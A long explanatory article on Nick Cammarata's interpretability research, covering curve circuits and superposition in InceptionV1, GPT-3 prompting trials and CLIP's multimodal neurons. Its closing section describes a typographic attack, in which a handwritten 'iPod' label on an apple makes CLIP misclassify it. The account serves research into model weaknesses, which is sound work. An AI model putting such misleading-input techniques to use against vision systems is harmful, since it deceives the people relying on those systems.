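# Nick Cammarata on circuits, multimodal neurons and understanding neural networks

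## Who Nick Cammarata is and what a circuit is

Nick Cammarata is an AI researcher who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. At OpenAI he belonged to the Clarity team and co-wrote papers on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. He also started a project there, published by OpenAI in 2023, in which one language model wrote explanations for the neurons of another. He now works at Goodfire, an AI startup. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata argues that he and much of the field misread their early evidence, and that researchers can understand most neurons directly. The essay drew enthusiasm and sharp criticism, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*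 (2026). In November he and four Goodfire colleagues published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire.

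### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers that reach it. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and, in InceptionV1, replaces a negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are activations in the previous layer, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose b is 0 and a neuron has a weight of 1 from a wheel detector, 1 from a window detector and −2 from a fur detector. If those three have activations of 3, 2 and 0, the neuron's activation is 5. If the fur detector's activation rises to 4, the total drops to −3 and the neuron does not activate. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, so nobody picks them by hand.

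Neurons in a language model affect later layers in a similarly simple way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain that each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a wheel or a curve at a given angle. It can correspond to a single neuron or to a weighted combination of neurons, which researchers call a direction. The obvious way to find out what a neuron tracks is to show the network many inputs and note when the neuron fires. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a neuron that fires for every dog and for nothing else, which probably represents dogs. This method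 can mislead, because a neuron that fires on every dog photograph might be responding to fur.

In feature visualization, an optimization program adjusts the pixels of an image, step by step, to push one neuron's activation as high as it can. For a curve-detecting neuron, the result is an image full of curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats this as causal evidence, since whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. Photographs are still necessary because they can reveal a second kind of input that also activates the neuron.

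A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, which together carry out a computation. The wheel, window and fur detectors described above form a small circuit with the neuron they feed into. Most of the circuits Olah and colleagues studied had fewer than a dozen features. In an image model, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so a circuit can also encode layout, such as windows above wheels.

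Polysemantic neurons, which appear to respond to several unrelated things, make this kind of reading difficult. The best-known example, from InceptionV1, fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so nobody can interpret that weight on its own.

The leading hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, exist is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. For example, a layer of four neurons can represent six things by giving each its own pair, since there are six ways to choose two neurons out of four. A car might switch on neurons 1 and 2, a dog neurons 1 and 3, and a boat neurons 2 and 4. A neuron in the next layer can then detect cars by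 adding up neurons 1 and 2 and firing only when the total exceeds 1.5. A dog alone gives a total of 1, so the car detector stays silent. But a dog in a boat switches on all four neurons, and the car detector fires even though there is no car. The arrangement therefore works only if things that share neurons rarely appear together. It also makes every neuron in the layer polysemantic, since each belongs to three pairs. Larger layers have far more room for superposition, because a space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

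A sparse autoencoder is a second model that researchers train to undo this packing. In the example, it would take the four activations as input, pass them through a wider layer of six or more units, and reproduce the original four as output. A penalty during training keeps most units in the wider layer at zero, which favours a solution with one unit for cars, one for dogs and so on. Researchers then study those units instead of the neurons, for instance to trace circuits. The drawback is that they are studying an approximation of the network. Sparse autoencoders may also be unnecessary in some cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that certain language-model neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

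Polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron, and superposition is one explanation for it. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Two neurons can mix two features, with one tracking their sum and the other their difference, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Superposition can also occur in one part of a network and not in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in a language model's residual stream but not in its neurons. Much of Cammarata's recent work depends on the distinction between polysemanticity and superposition, because he accepts that many neurons looked polysemantic but disputes the reason.

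### The three claims of *Zoom In*

*Zoom In* appeared in the online journal Distill on March 10, 2020, and made the case for studying networks at this scale. It rests on three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
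3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims "deliberately speculative". They modeled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, on how cells form, was badly wrong. The researchers thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of such an error.

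They based the first claim on thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons, which had persuaded them that the typical neuron is understandable. They acknowledged that other researchers disagreed. Some held that image networks respond mainly to texture, and others that neurons which seemed meaningful had been misread. A neuron that makes no sense doesn't refute the claim, because a feature may be any direction, and the meaningful one may lie along some other combination of neurons. Cammarata's 2026 position is bolder in this respect, since it concerns the neurons themselves.

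The second claim is easier to test. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and if the circuit is small enough, they can work out the prediction mathematically. Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability to work like a natural science, with statements that an experiment could prove false, and thought circuits were small enough to allow this. However, a true statement about a dozen features falls far short of describing how the whole model behaves.

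They had the least evidence for the third claim, and described it as "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image models with different designs, and also in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. Earlier researchers had found that neurons in different networks often fire together, but this doesn't show that the neurons detect the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would fire together too. If the third claim is false, researchers could continue studying circuits, but they would have to concentrate on a few important models, whereas otherwise they might compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

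### The Circuits thread and Cammarata's part in it

*Zoom In* opened a series in Distill called the Circuits thread. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group could hope to go through them one at a time. The organizers invited outsiders to help, and anyone could join the discussion in an open Slack channel or ask there for a small project. The thread consisted of short articles, each on a single circuit or a small family of features, alongside critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. The organizers described its contents as early-stage exploratory research.

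Much of the raw material was also public. OpenAI Microscope is an online collection of images showing what neurons in vision models respond to, and it lets readers check a claim about a neuron without running the model. It also includes awkward cases, such as the neurons cited in the LessWrong post on superposition, which fire on unrelated clusters like "poetry" and "dice".

Citations of the whole thread begin with Cammarata's name only because its authors are listed alphabetically. According to the contribution notes at the end of *Zoom In*, Chris Olah wrote most of the text, and Cammarata was "deeply involved" in its framing and final revisions. In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights. Gabriel Goh extended that work, and Cammarata then took it up. He traced much larger and deeper circuits, greatly increased the number of neurons the team could explain from their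 weights, and studied curve detectors in detail. He also helped build the team's software and introduced the link to systems biology, where researchers look for patterns of connection (motifs) that recur across many networks of genes or cells.

### Informal evidence: the GPT-3 trials

Cammarata has inspected neurons and weights by hand, retrained networks to see how their neurons change, and worked on automated scoring of explanations. He has also posted many informal observations, mostly on Twitter, about the language model GPT-3 and meditation.

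GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continues whatever text it is given. Kevin Lacker, who gave it an informal Turing test that year, found that it answered absurd questions as if they made sense. When he asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it replied that it takes two. Cammarata answered on Twitter that the problem was the text before the questions. GPT-3 was "not trying to be right", he wrote, and was only predicting what the AI in the conversation would be likely to reply. He added an opening that described a conversation with "a brilliant AI" which answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", along with two examples of nonsense. With that opening, GPT-3 flagged nonsense questions that it would otherwise have answered.

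The result was a useful correction to Lacker because a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another. Gwern (2020) wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A success also needs interpreting, though. Cammarata told Arram Sabeti that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky.

Sabeti tested the idea more widely in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, with a longer prompt and settings that always returned the likeliest next word. GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. It at first dismissed a sensible question about how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that every example in the prompt beginning with "How" was nonsense. Adding two sensible ones fixed the error, and the final tally counts that question as a success. The tally leaves out eight sensible questions that Sabeti wrote to resemble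 the nonsense examples. GPT-3 dismissed six of them, including one on why Hawaii has so many rainbows, so it was relying partly on surface wording to identify nonsense.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis also suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) used a later version of the prompt, added "I don't know" as a third permitted answer, and published every question he asked. GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, an odd question with a plain answer. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance on a very small sample, but "certainly not reliable".

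A handful of transcripts could not distinguish between these explanations. They show that GPT-3 can reply correctly to some nonsense questions, but not how often it does so or what in the question triggers the reply. A single reply can also hide how likely the model was to answer differently. When Sabeti repeated Cammarata's question about how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of about 36% as the first word. The second most likely first word, at 17.5%, led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks.

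Cammarata also posted over several years about keeping a journal with GPT-3. In Every's *GPT-3 Is the Best Journal You've Ever Used*, Dan Shipper recounts that he started doing the same after seeing those posts. These accounts are evidence of what people found the model useful for, but they don't explain how it works.

### Informal evidence: meditation and jhana

In Buddhism, jhanas are states of deep absorption that meditators reach by concentrating on an object and then on the pleasant sensation that arises. According to Asterisk's *Manufacturing Bliss*, Cammarata heard of them through the Qualia Research Institute, a network of researchers who study consciousness. He tried to reach them for several years without success, turned to therapy and other kinds of meditation, and reached the first jhana in the summer of 2021. On Twitter he called the experience "clean joy" and the "freest of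 free lunches".

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought these reports to a wider audience in October 2022 with *Nick Cammarata on Jhana*. Cammarata says jhana is far more pleasurable than sex, available on demand and free of side effects, yet he often forgets it is an option. Alexander was most interested in the forgetting. Pleasure normally reinforces whatever produced it, so people and animals seek it again. If Cammarata's description is right, jhana is intensely pleasant but barely reinforcing, and Alexander doubted that standard models of reward could explain this.

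Some readers didn't accept the premise. In *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*, Alexander quoted one who objected that meditators are "just saying stuff about their internal state", with less potential evidence than people who profess telekinesis, and that such claims win easy admiration. The objection is fair about the intensity of the pleasure, since nobody else can check it. It is weaker against the claim about reinforcement, which is partly about behaviour, namely how often people who can enter the state bother to. Diaries kept by a few dozen meditators would be a first step towards testing that.

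Brain imaging offers limited evidence that something unusual happens during jhana. Asterisk describes a 2013 study that found activity in one meditator's reward system during jhana, a 2019 study of 29 meditators whose brain activity resembled that of non-REM sleep, and a 2023 case study that found distinctive patterns of activity in one person. These studies can't show that the state feels as good as Cammarata reports, or that different meditators mean the same thing by the word. Cammarata also may not be typical, since he describes his everyday mood as unusually high.

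Neither Alexander nor Asterisk reports that Cammarata drew any conclusion about AI from his meditation. Alexander poses the puzzle about reward, which concerns human brains.

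## Neurons and circuits in the image classifier InceptionV1

Cammarata's most detailed work on InceptionV1 concerns ten neurons in an early layer called 3b, each of which responds to curves facing a particular way. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues chose curves for *Curve Detectors* (2020) because curves are a small step beyond edges, which nearly everyone agreed image networks detect, and because researchers can draw as many curves as they need. The study took months, although they had expected it to take a week.

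### Tests of the curve detectors

To count as a curve detector, a neuron must fire because of curves and not because of something that tends to accompany them. It must respond to curves of any colour, texture or brightness, and it must not also detect something else. Together, the curve detectors should cover every orientation.

The team began with feature visualization. Every run produced curves, even when they added a term to the optimization that rewards variety. If the neuron had responded about equally to curves and faces, some runs would have produced faces. Feature visualization doesn't explain weaker activations.

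The team studied the whole range using ImageNet photographs and a single neuron, 3b:379. InceptionV1 applies each neuron at many positions in an image, and this one fires in only 11% of cases. The team sorted patches of the photographs by how strongly they activated the neuron. Clean curves in the expected orientation produced the strongest activations, and curves that were too flat or slightly tilted produced weaker ones. Straight lines tended to give totals near zero, and curves facing more than 45 degrees away from the expected orientation gave the most negative totals.

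Many of the top patches showed clocks, so 3b:379 might have been a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379, which gives each earlier neuron's contribution. Feature visualizations of those contributions showed curves.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing their activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Almost all the patches that activated the neuron strongly were curves, but weak activations often came from patches he had labelled unrelated. Because strong activations are so rare, most of the patches he would call curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all.

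The team argued that strong activations matter more than their number suggests, because they have more effect on later layers. They therefore weighted each activation level by its size:

contribution = activation × how often that activation occurs

For example, if a neuron fires at 1 on 900 patches and at 30 on 30 patches, each group contributes 900 to its output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They had some grounds for this, since their visualizations revealed faint curves in patches that Cammarata had passed over, and looking at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages. But those visualizations were built from the neuron's own inputs, so they aren't an independent check on the labels. Having a second person label the same patches would have been a better check.

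Next, the team rotated photographs that activated one of the curve detectors. As that detector's activation fell, the detector for the next orientation became more active. The ten neurons therefore detect the same shape at different angles.

Photographs don't come with measurements of radius or angle, so the team also drew curves. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. However, the detectors are fragile, because barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

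A neuron might pass all these tests by responding to any shape with the right orientation, so the team drew angles and gradually rounded their corners. The neurons fired more strongly as the corners became rounder.

The ten neurons leave gaps between some orientations, and neurons that detect double curves help fill them. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and found curve features at missing orientations. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, used a second model that groups directions into blocks. A single block was active for curves at every angle, and the position within the block gave the angle. They conclude that the ten neurons and Gorton's features are slices of one continuous representation. This is compatible with each neuron being a curve detector, but suggests that individual neurons may not be the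 best unit of analysis, even for curves.

### Comparison with curve neurons in the brain

The team modelled their drawings on neuroscience experiments that used drawn shapes to study curve-detecting neurons in animals, and they noticed an odd similarity between InceptionV1 and a macaque neuron. InceptionV1's curve detectors fire more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the markings on the rim of a clock. Other researchers had applied a process similar to feature visualization to a single neuron in a macaque's V4, a brain area where some neurons respond to curves. One of the images that activated it most was a circle with lines sticking out of it. The team called the similarity weak evidence.

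Fel and colleagues compare their block's representation of angle to that in the earlier visual areas V1 and V2. Neurons in V4 also encode where on an object a curve lies, and the researchers expect to find that richer code only in deeper layers of InceptionV1.

### How lines combine into curves

These tests establish what the neurons respond to, but not how the network computes the response. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced the computation through the weights:

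1. Neurons near the input detect edges at particular angles.
2. The next neurons combine edges that line up into rough lines.
3. Rough lines combine into clean lines and small, early curves.
4. The neurons in 3b combine lines and early curves into full curves.

At each step, a neuron has positive weights from detectors that match the direction of its preferred shape at each point. An arch detector, for instance, has positive weights from detectors for rising lines on the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right. Its weights from early curve detectors that face the opposite way are negative, so a bowl shape suppresses it. Olah and colleagues had shown part of this in *Zoom In*, where the positive weights from an early curve detector to a full one form a curve.

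To test this account, Olah wrote the weights for a set of artificial curve detectors by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1, and Cammarata expanded the work for publication. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. On drawn curves, the artificial neurons' activations roughly matched those of the real ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they worked less well with varied colours and textures. The algorithm the team describes is therefore enough to detect simple curves. The real neurons also have many small weights that the team couldn't explain, some of which may help with photographs.

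### Other findings from the Circuits thread

The curve circuit is much easier to explain because its parts repeat. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* describes how networks learn rotated copies of the same feature, with weights that rotate to match. Anyone who understands one curve detector therefore largely understands all ten, and this repetition cuts the work of explaining the circuit about fiftyfold. *Visualizing Weights* introduced a way to read such circuits by labelling each neuron with its feature visualization, much as programmers give variables meaningful names.

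*An Overview of Early Vision* sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the filters in the first layer detect either lines or contrasting colours, while those in layer 3b fall into more than a dozen categories, including small heads and loops. Some of the families were grouped only for convenience.

Two articles concern how the network's design affects where features form. Layer 3b splits into parallel branches, and *Branch Specialization* found that the curve-related neurons were all in one branch, according to Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill*. *Weight Banding* found that weights in the final layer of common image models form horizontal bands, and linked the bands to the averaging over image positions that those models do right after that layer.

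*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer 3a that nobody had predicted. They fire where fine detail meets a smooth area, as when a bird in sharp focus sits against a blurred background. Neurons in later layers use them to find the boundaries of objects. The researchers found similar neurons in three other networks, about a third of the way through each network.

### The main objection to inspection

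Researchers choose which neurons to write about and may choose those that are easy to understand. They can also misread a visualization, since it is an artificial image that someone has to interpret.

In *Curve Detectors*, the team responded by studying the same neurons in many ways, reasoning that tests with different weaknesses are unlikely to all mislead in the same direction. The high-low frequency detectors are also evidence against the suspicion that researchers only find what they expect.

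This is a good answer for the curve detectors, but the team spent only a few minutes on many other neurons. They thought a feature visualization and a set of photographs were usually enough to reveal a neuron's main function. Cammarata later said that this approach failed on the most famous neuron in the network.

### The cat-and-car neuron and the car-in-dog circuit

The cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, also fires for cat legs. In 2020, Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the things that activate it have something in common, because the feature visualizations showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

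Cammarata now says there is one. Newsroom America reports that he thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, adds that a fox's pointed face, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels push its total below zero. Cammarata blames the earlier reading on the feature visualization software. ImageNet has many images of cats and dogs, so optimizing an image to raise an activation tends to add fur and whiskers whether or not the neuron detects them. His team adjusted the software to follow how activations build up in real photographs, and looked at what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it.

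The explanation is plausible and accounts for images unrelated to cats or cars, but the 2020 team's reading was also plausible. The tests used on the curve detectors would provide stronger evidence. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, plain drawings of a V should activate it, and the activation should fall as the point becomes rounder. A cat's face with its pointed outline hidden should activate it much less. The round shapes are weaker evidence about the neuron's role because InceptionV1 replaces negative totals with zero, so later layers can't distinguish a wheel that strongly suppresses the neuron from an image that leaves it just below zero.

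The other famous example is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. In layer 4c, one neuron identifies cars by detecting windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature appears to be spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, and thought that later layers could recover the car feature because cars and dogs rarely appear together.

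That explanation requires later neurons to combine the "dog" neurons in a way that recovers the car. Cammarata says no later neurons do this. He also says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no second published example. Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace the circuit and cut connections one at a time. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking at the photographer.

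The same article reports that the signal feeds circuits that classify cars as well as ones that classify dogs, so later layers use these neurons when the image shows a car. For Cammarata's account to hold, those layers must use the neurons as evidence of a front view and get the evidence that the object is a car from elsewhere. Cutting the front-facing neurons' connections can test this. If he is right, cars should become harder to recognise from the front, with little effect on cars seen from the side.

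### Retraining InceptionV1

InceptionV1's deep layers looked confusing, and when the Circuits team first studied the last one, they found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design, which he thinks left the later layers too little room for what they had to represent, and says weak tools made the problem look worse.

He tested this by training new versions of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that later designers introduced to help deep layers learn. After these changes, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Since the number of neurons was the same, a shortage of neurons can't by itself explain why the original's last layer was hard to interpret.

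The last layer is a fairly easy case, though. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons, so there is room for about one neuron per class. Smaller versions are more informative, because if a shortage of neurons makes networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron, the smallest networks should be the hardest to interpret. Cammarata trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

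Leiphone describes a more extreme version, in which Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the ten separate curve detectors. This result doesn't rule out superposition in deeper layers. Superposition would cause errors in 3b because lines, curves and textures often occur in the same part of an image, but features in deeper layers, such as dogs and cars, seldom occur together.

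Cammarata changed both the network and the tools between the figures of almost none and 99–100%, so comparing them doesn't show how much each change contributed. Leiphone reports that the share of interpretable neurons rises substantially when he looks at the original network with the new tools, so part of the improvement comes from the tools. The size of the remaining improvement depends on what counts as easy to interpret, and labelling neurons blind, as Cammarata did for 3b:379, would make that judgement more reliable.

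### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to things that appear unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these cases by recursive generalization, an idea that first appeared in a 2021 paper on CLIP. A neuron first learns to detect one thing, then related things as training continues. In a language model, for example, he found a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who didn't know about the "diy" step might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

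Researchers learn almost nothing from the pairing if superposition explains it, because the network could just as well have paired "iy" with something else. If the explanation is recursive generalization, each new function develops from an earlier one, and researchers can work out why the neuron has it.

A person can link almost any two things in a few steps, so a plausible chain of associations can be wrong. Leiphone gives an example from an image model, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Such a chain is convincing only if the steps appear during training in the order the explanation requires. Researchers can check the order by saving copies of the network as it trains. A stricter test would be to use an early copy to predict what a neuron will respond to next, before looking at a later copy.

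### Whether the retrained network explains the original

The redesigned network shows that a network of InceptionV1's size, trained on the same images, can be easy to interpret. That undermines the argument that the original had to pack unrelated features together, but the original may still have done so. Two networks can perform the same task with different internal arrangements, and the architectural changes may have removed superposition that the original had.

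Cammarata has more direct evidence from retraining the original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers. He picked the least interpretable neurons he could find and followed them through training. They were growing into neighbouring territory, as recursive generalization predicts. This evidence is more persuasive than clear examples would be because he chose the hardest cases.

Training starts from random weights, so each run produces different neurons. The cat-and-car neuron and the car-in-dog circuit exist only in the network that the Circuits team studied. Retraining the network cannot show what they do, so the evidence for Cammarata's new reading of them must come from tests of the original weights.

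## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

InceptionV1 learned from photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, while OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the internet. Some of CLIP's neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described these multimodal neurons in Distill a year after *Zoom In*.

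### How CLIP works and who studied it

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how well the image and caption match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks together on these scores. For example, three images and their captions can form nine pairs, and training raises the scores of the three correct pairs relative to the other six.

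The finished model can sort images into categories it never trained on. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one that best matches the image.

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but focused on the vision side of a mid-sized version called RN50-x4. Its last convolutional layer has about 2,560 neurons. The team checked 50 of them and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet interpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could plausibly be from 64% to 88%.

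Gabriel Goh led the research and discovered the multimodal neurons. According to the paper's contribution notes, Cammarata linked them to similar neurons in the brain, a connection that became the paper's framing. He wrote the sections on people and emotions, and labelled more than 1,500 images to measure what neurons respond to at different levels of activation.

### Faceted feature visualization

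Ordinary feature visualization, which optimizes an image to make one neuron fire, works poorly when several kinds of image activate the neuron. A neuron for grocery stores may respond to both shop fronts and interiors. The optimization tends to blend the two into nonsense or show only one. Goh developed faceted feature visualization to steer the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text or indoor scenes:

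1. Researchers collect images of the theme.
2. They train a simple classifier to tell those images from ordinary ones using activations in CLIP's lower layers. This gives each lower-layer activation a weight, wᵢ.
3. They optimize an image x to maximize this objective:

f(g(x)) + Σ wᵢ × gᵢ(x) × (slope of f with respect to gᵢ)

Here g(x) is the set of lower-layer activations and f(g(x)) is the activation of the neuron under study. The slope is how fast that neuron's activation rises as one lower-layer activation rises.

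Suppose the theme is faces and the neuron represents happiness. A smile detector and an ear detector both have a weight of 1, with activations of 2 and 4. If the slopes are 0.5 for smiles and 0 for ears, the smile detector adds 1 to the objective and the ear detector adds nothing. Without the slope, the ear detector would add 4, and the optimization would fill the image with face parts unrelated to happiness. The team tried that simpler objective and got far worse images.

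Researchers generated images for CLIP's emotion neurons with faces as the theme, and got smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces. These images show what kind of face activates each neuron. They are weak evidence that faces contribute much to the neuron's activation, because the researchers chose the theme.

### Person neurons

The Spider-Man neuron, number 244, responds to photographs of people in the costume, to comic drawings, to the written word "spider" and to actual spiders.

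The team measured a Donald Trump neuron more thoroughly by sampling about 650 images across its range of activation and sorting them by hand into categories, without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. These images included caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

This test shows that strong activations nearly always mean Trump, but not how many pictures of him the neuron misses, so the team also searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches. Photographs of Trump activated the neuron most strongly, while those of close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it less.

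Some images pushed the neuron's total below zero. The team searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten images for each. Their totals were mostly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero, and specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., had the strongest effect. Cammarata found that negative totals often make sense in this way, but the network sets them to zero before they reach later layers, as InceptionV1 does.

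Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model. Most people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own, and the model represents them with combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps represent Pence. CLIP can also often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city, nor any neat combination of neurons for "California" and "city". A list of readable neurons can therefore leave out things the model can recognise.

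### Comparison with "Halle Berry" cells

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported that single cells in the human brain responded to particular people. They recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in her Catwoman costume, for drawings of her, and for her written name. Feucht and Bau (2024) recount in *Neuron Interpretation* that it did not fire for other famous actors.

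The resemblance to the Spider-Man neuron is close. Goh and colleagues knew of no such neuron in earlier image models, though they thought some might exist. For example, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects human faces barely responds to drawings of faces or to text. Goh said in Axios' *Seeing like an AI* that the brain and artificial networks like CLIP appear to be converging on similar ways of organizing information.

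That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. CLIP is trained to match pictures with words, which obviously encourages features that cover both. Feucht finds the comparison "a little bit weird" for this reason, and adds that the brain cells are themselves contentious. Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, later came to doubt that line of work.

CLIP's neurons also respond to looser associations. Its Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and its morning neuron fires for breakfast. Goh and colleagues avoided calling these "concept neurons", a term neuroscientists have used for similar brain cells, because it might encourage people to read too much into them. They instead compared the neurons to topics in a language model, which group words that tend to occur together.

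### How neurons combine into classes and emotions

The team trained a sparse linear classifier to see how CLIP uses these neurons. The classifier scores each ImageNet class by adding up weighted activations, and it used only three neurons per class on average. A neuron for birds raised the scores for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, while one for string instruments raised the scores for violins and banjos.

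The class "piggy bank" draws on neuron 1330, which the team calls the finance neuron:

piggy-bank score = w × finance + contributions from other neurons

If the finance neuron's weight were 2, an activation of 4 would add 8 to the score, whatever caused it. Both a piggy bank and the written text "$$$" can activate the neuron.

The sparse classifier put the right class among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images. The classifier the team used for their later attacks put the right class first for 74.2%. Three neurons per class therefore explain part of how CLIP's features support classification, but leave out a good deal.

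Captions can play the same role as the classifier's weights. Ignoring where things are in the image, the team approximated CLIP's matching score as:

score = (x · Wt) / (|x| |t|)

Here x is the list of vision-neuron activations, t is the list for the caption, W is a fixed grid of weights, and |x| and |t| are the lengths of the two lists. For any caption, Wt gives a weight for each vision neuron.

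The team applied this to captions such as "I am feeling bored" for a long list of emotions, and looked for the few neurons that best distinguished them. CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons, but English has many more words for emotions. Cammarata found that the model represents many of the others as sums. "Bored" is relaxed plus grumpy, and "jealous" is success plus grumpy. The sum for "intimate" includes a subtraction:

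intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

If all three weights had a size of 1, an image with activations of 2 for the smile, 1 for the heart and 0 for sickness would score 3. If a sickbed in the image raised the sickness activation to 2, the score would fall to 1. In a passage quoted on the discussion site Tildes, OpenAI called this a reductive view of intimacy because it excludes tender moments with a loved one who is ill.

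To check each sum, the team ran CLIP on a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the most important neuron, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This is causal evidence for one term in each sum. The other terms are less certain, since the team also manually removed neurons that responded to pairs of letters.

The team then arranged all the emotions in a map that resembled the "feeling wheels" psychologists draw. When they reduced the data to two dimensions, these roughly matched the two that psychologists often use for mood, how pleasant a feeling is and how intense it is. The resemblance is less surprising given that CLIP learned from captions people wrote, and that the team took their emotion words from a list that such wheels are based on.

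### Typographic attacks

If written words activate the same neurons as objects do, a written word should be able to make CLIP misidentify an object. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read, and suggested testing this prediction. Chelsea Voss ran the tests. In the best-known one, the team put a handwritten "iPod" label on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

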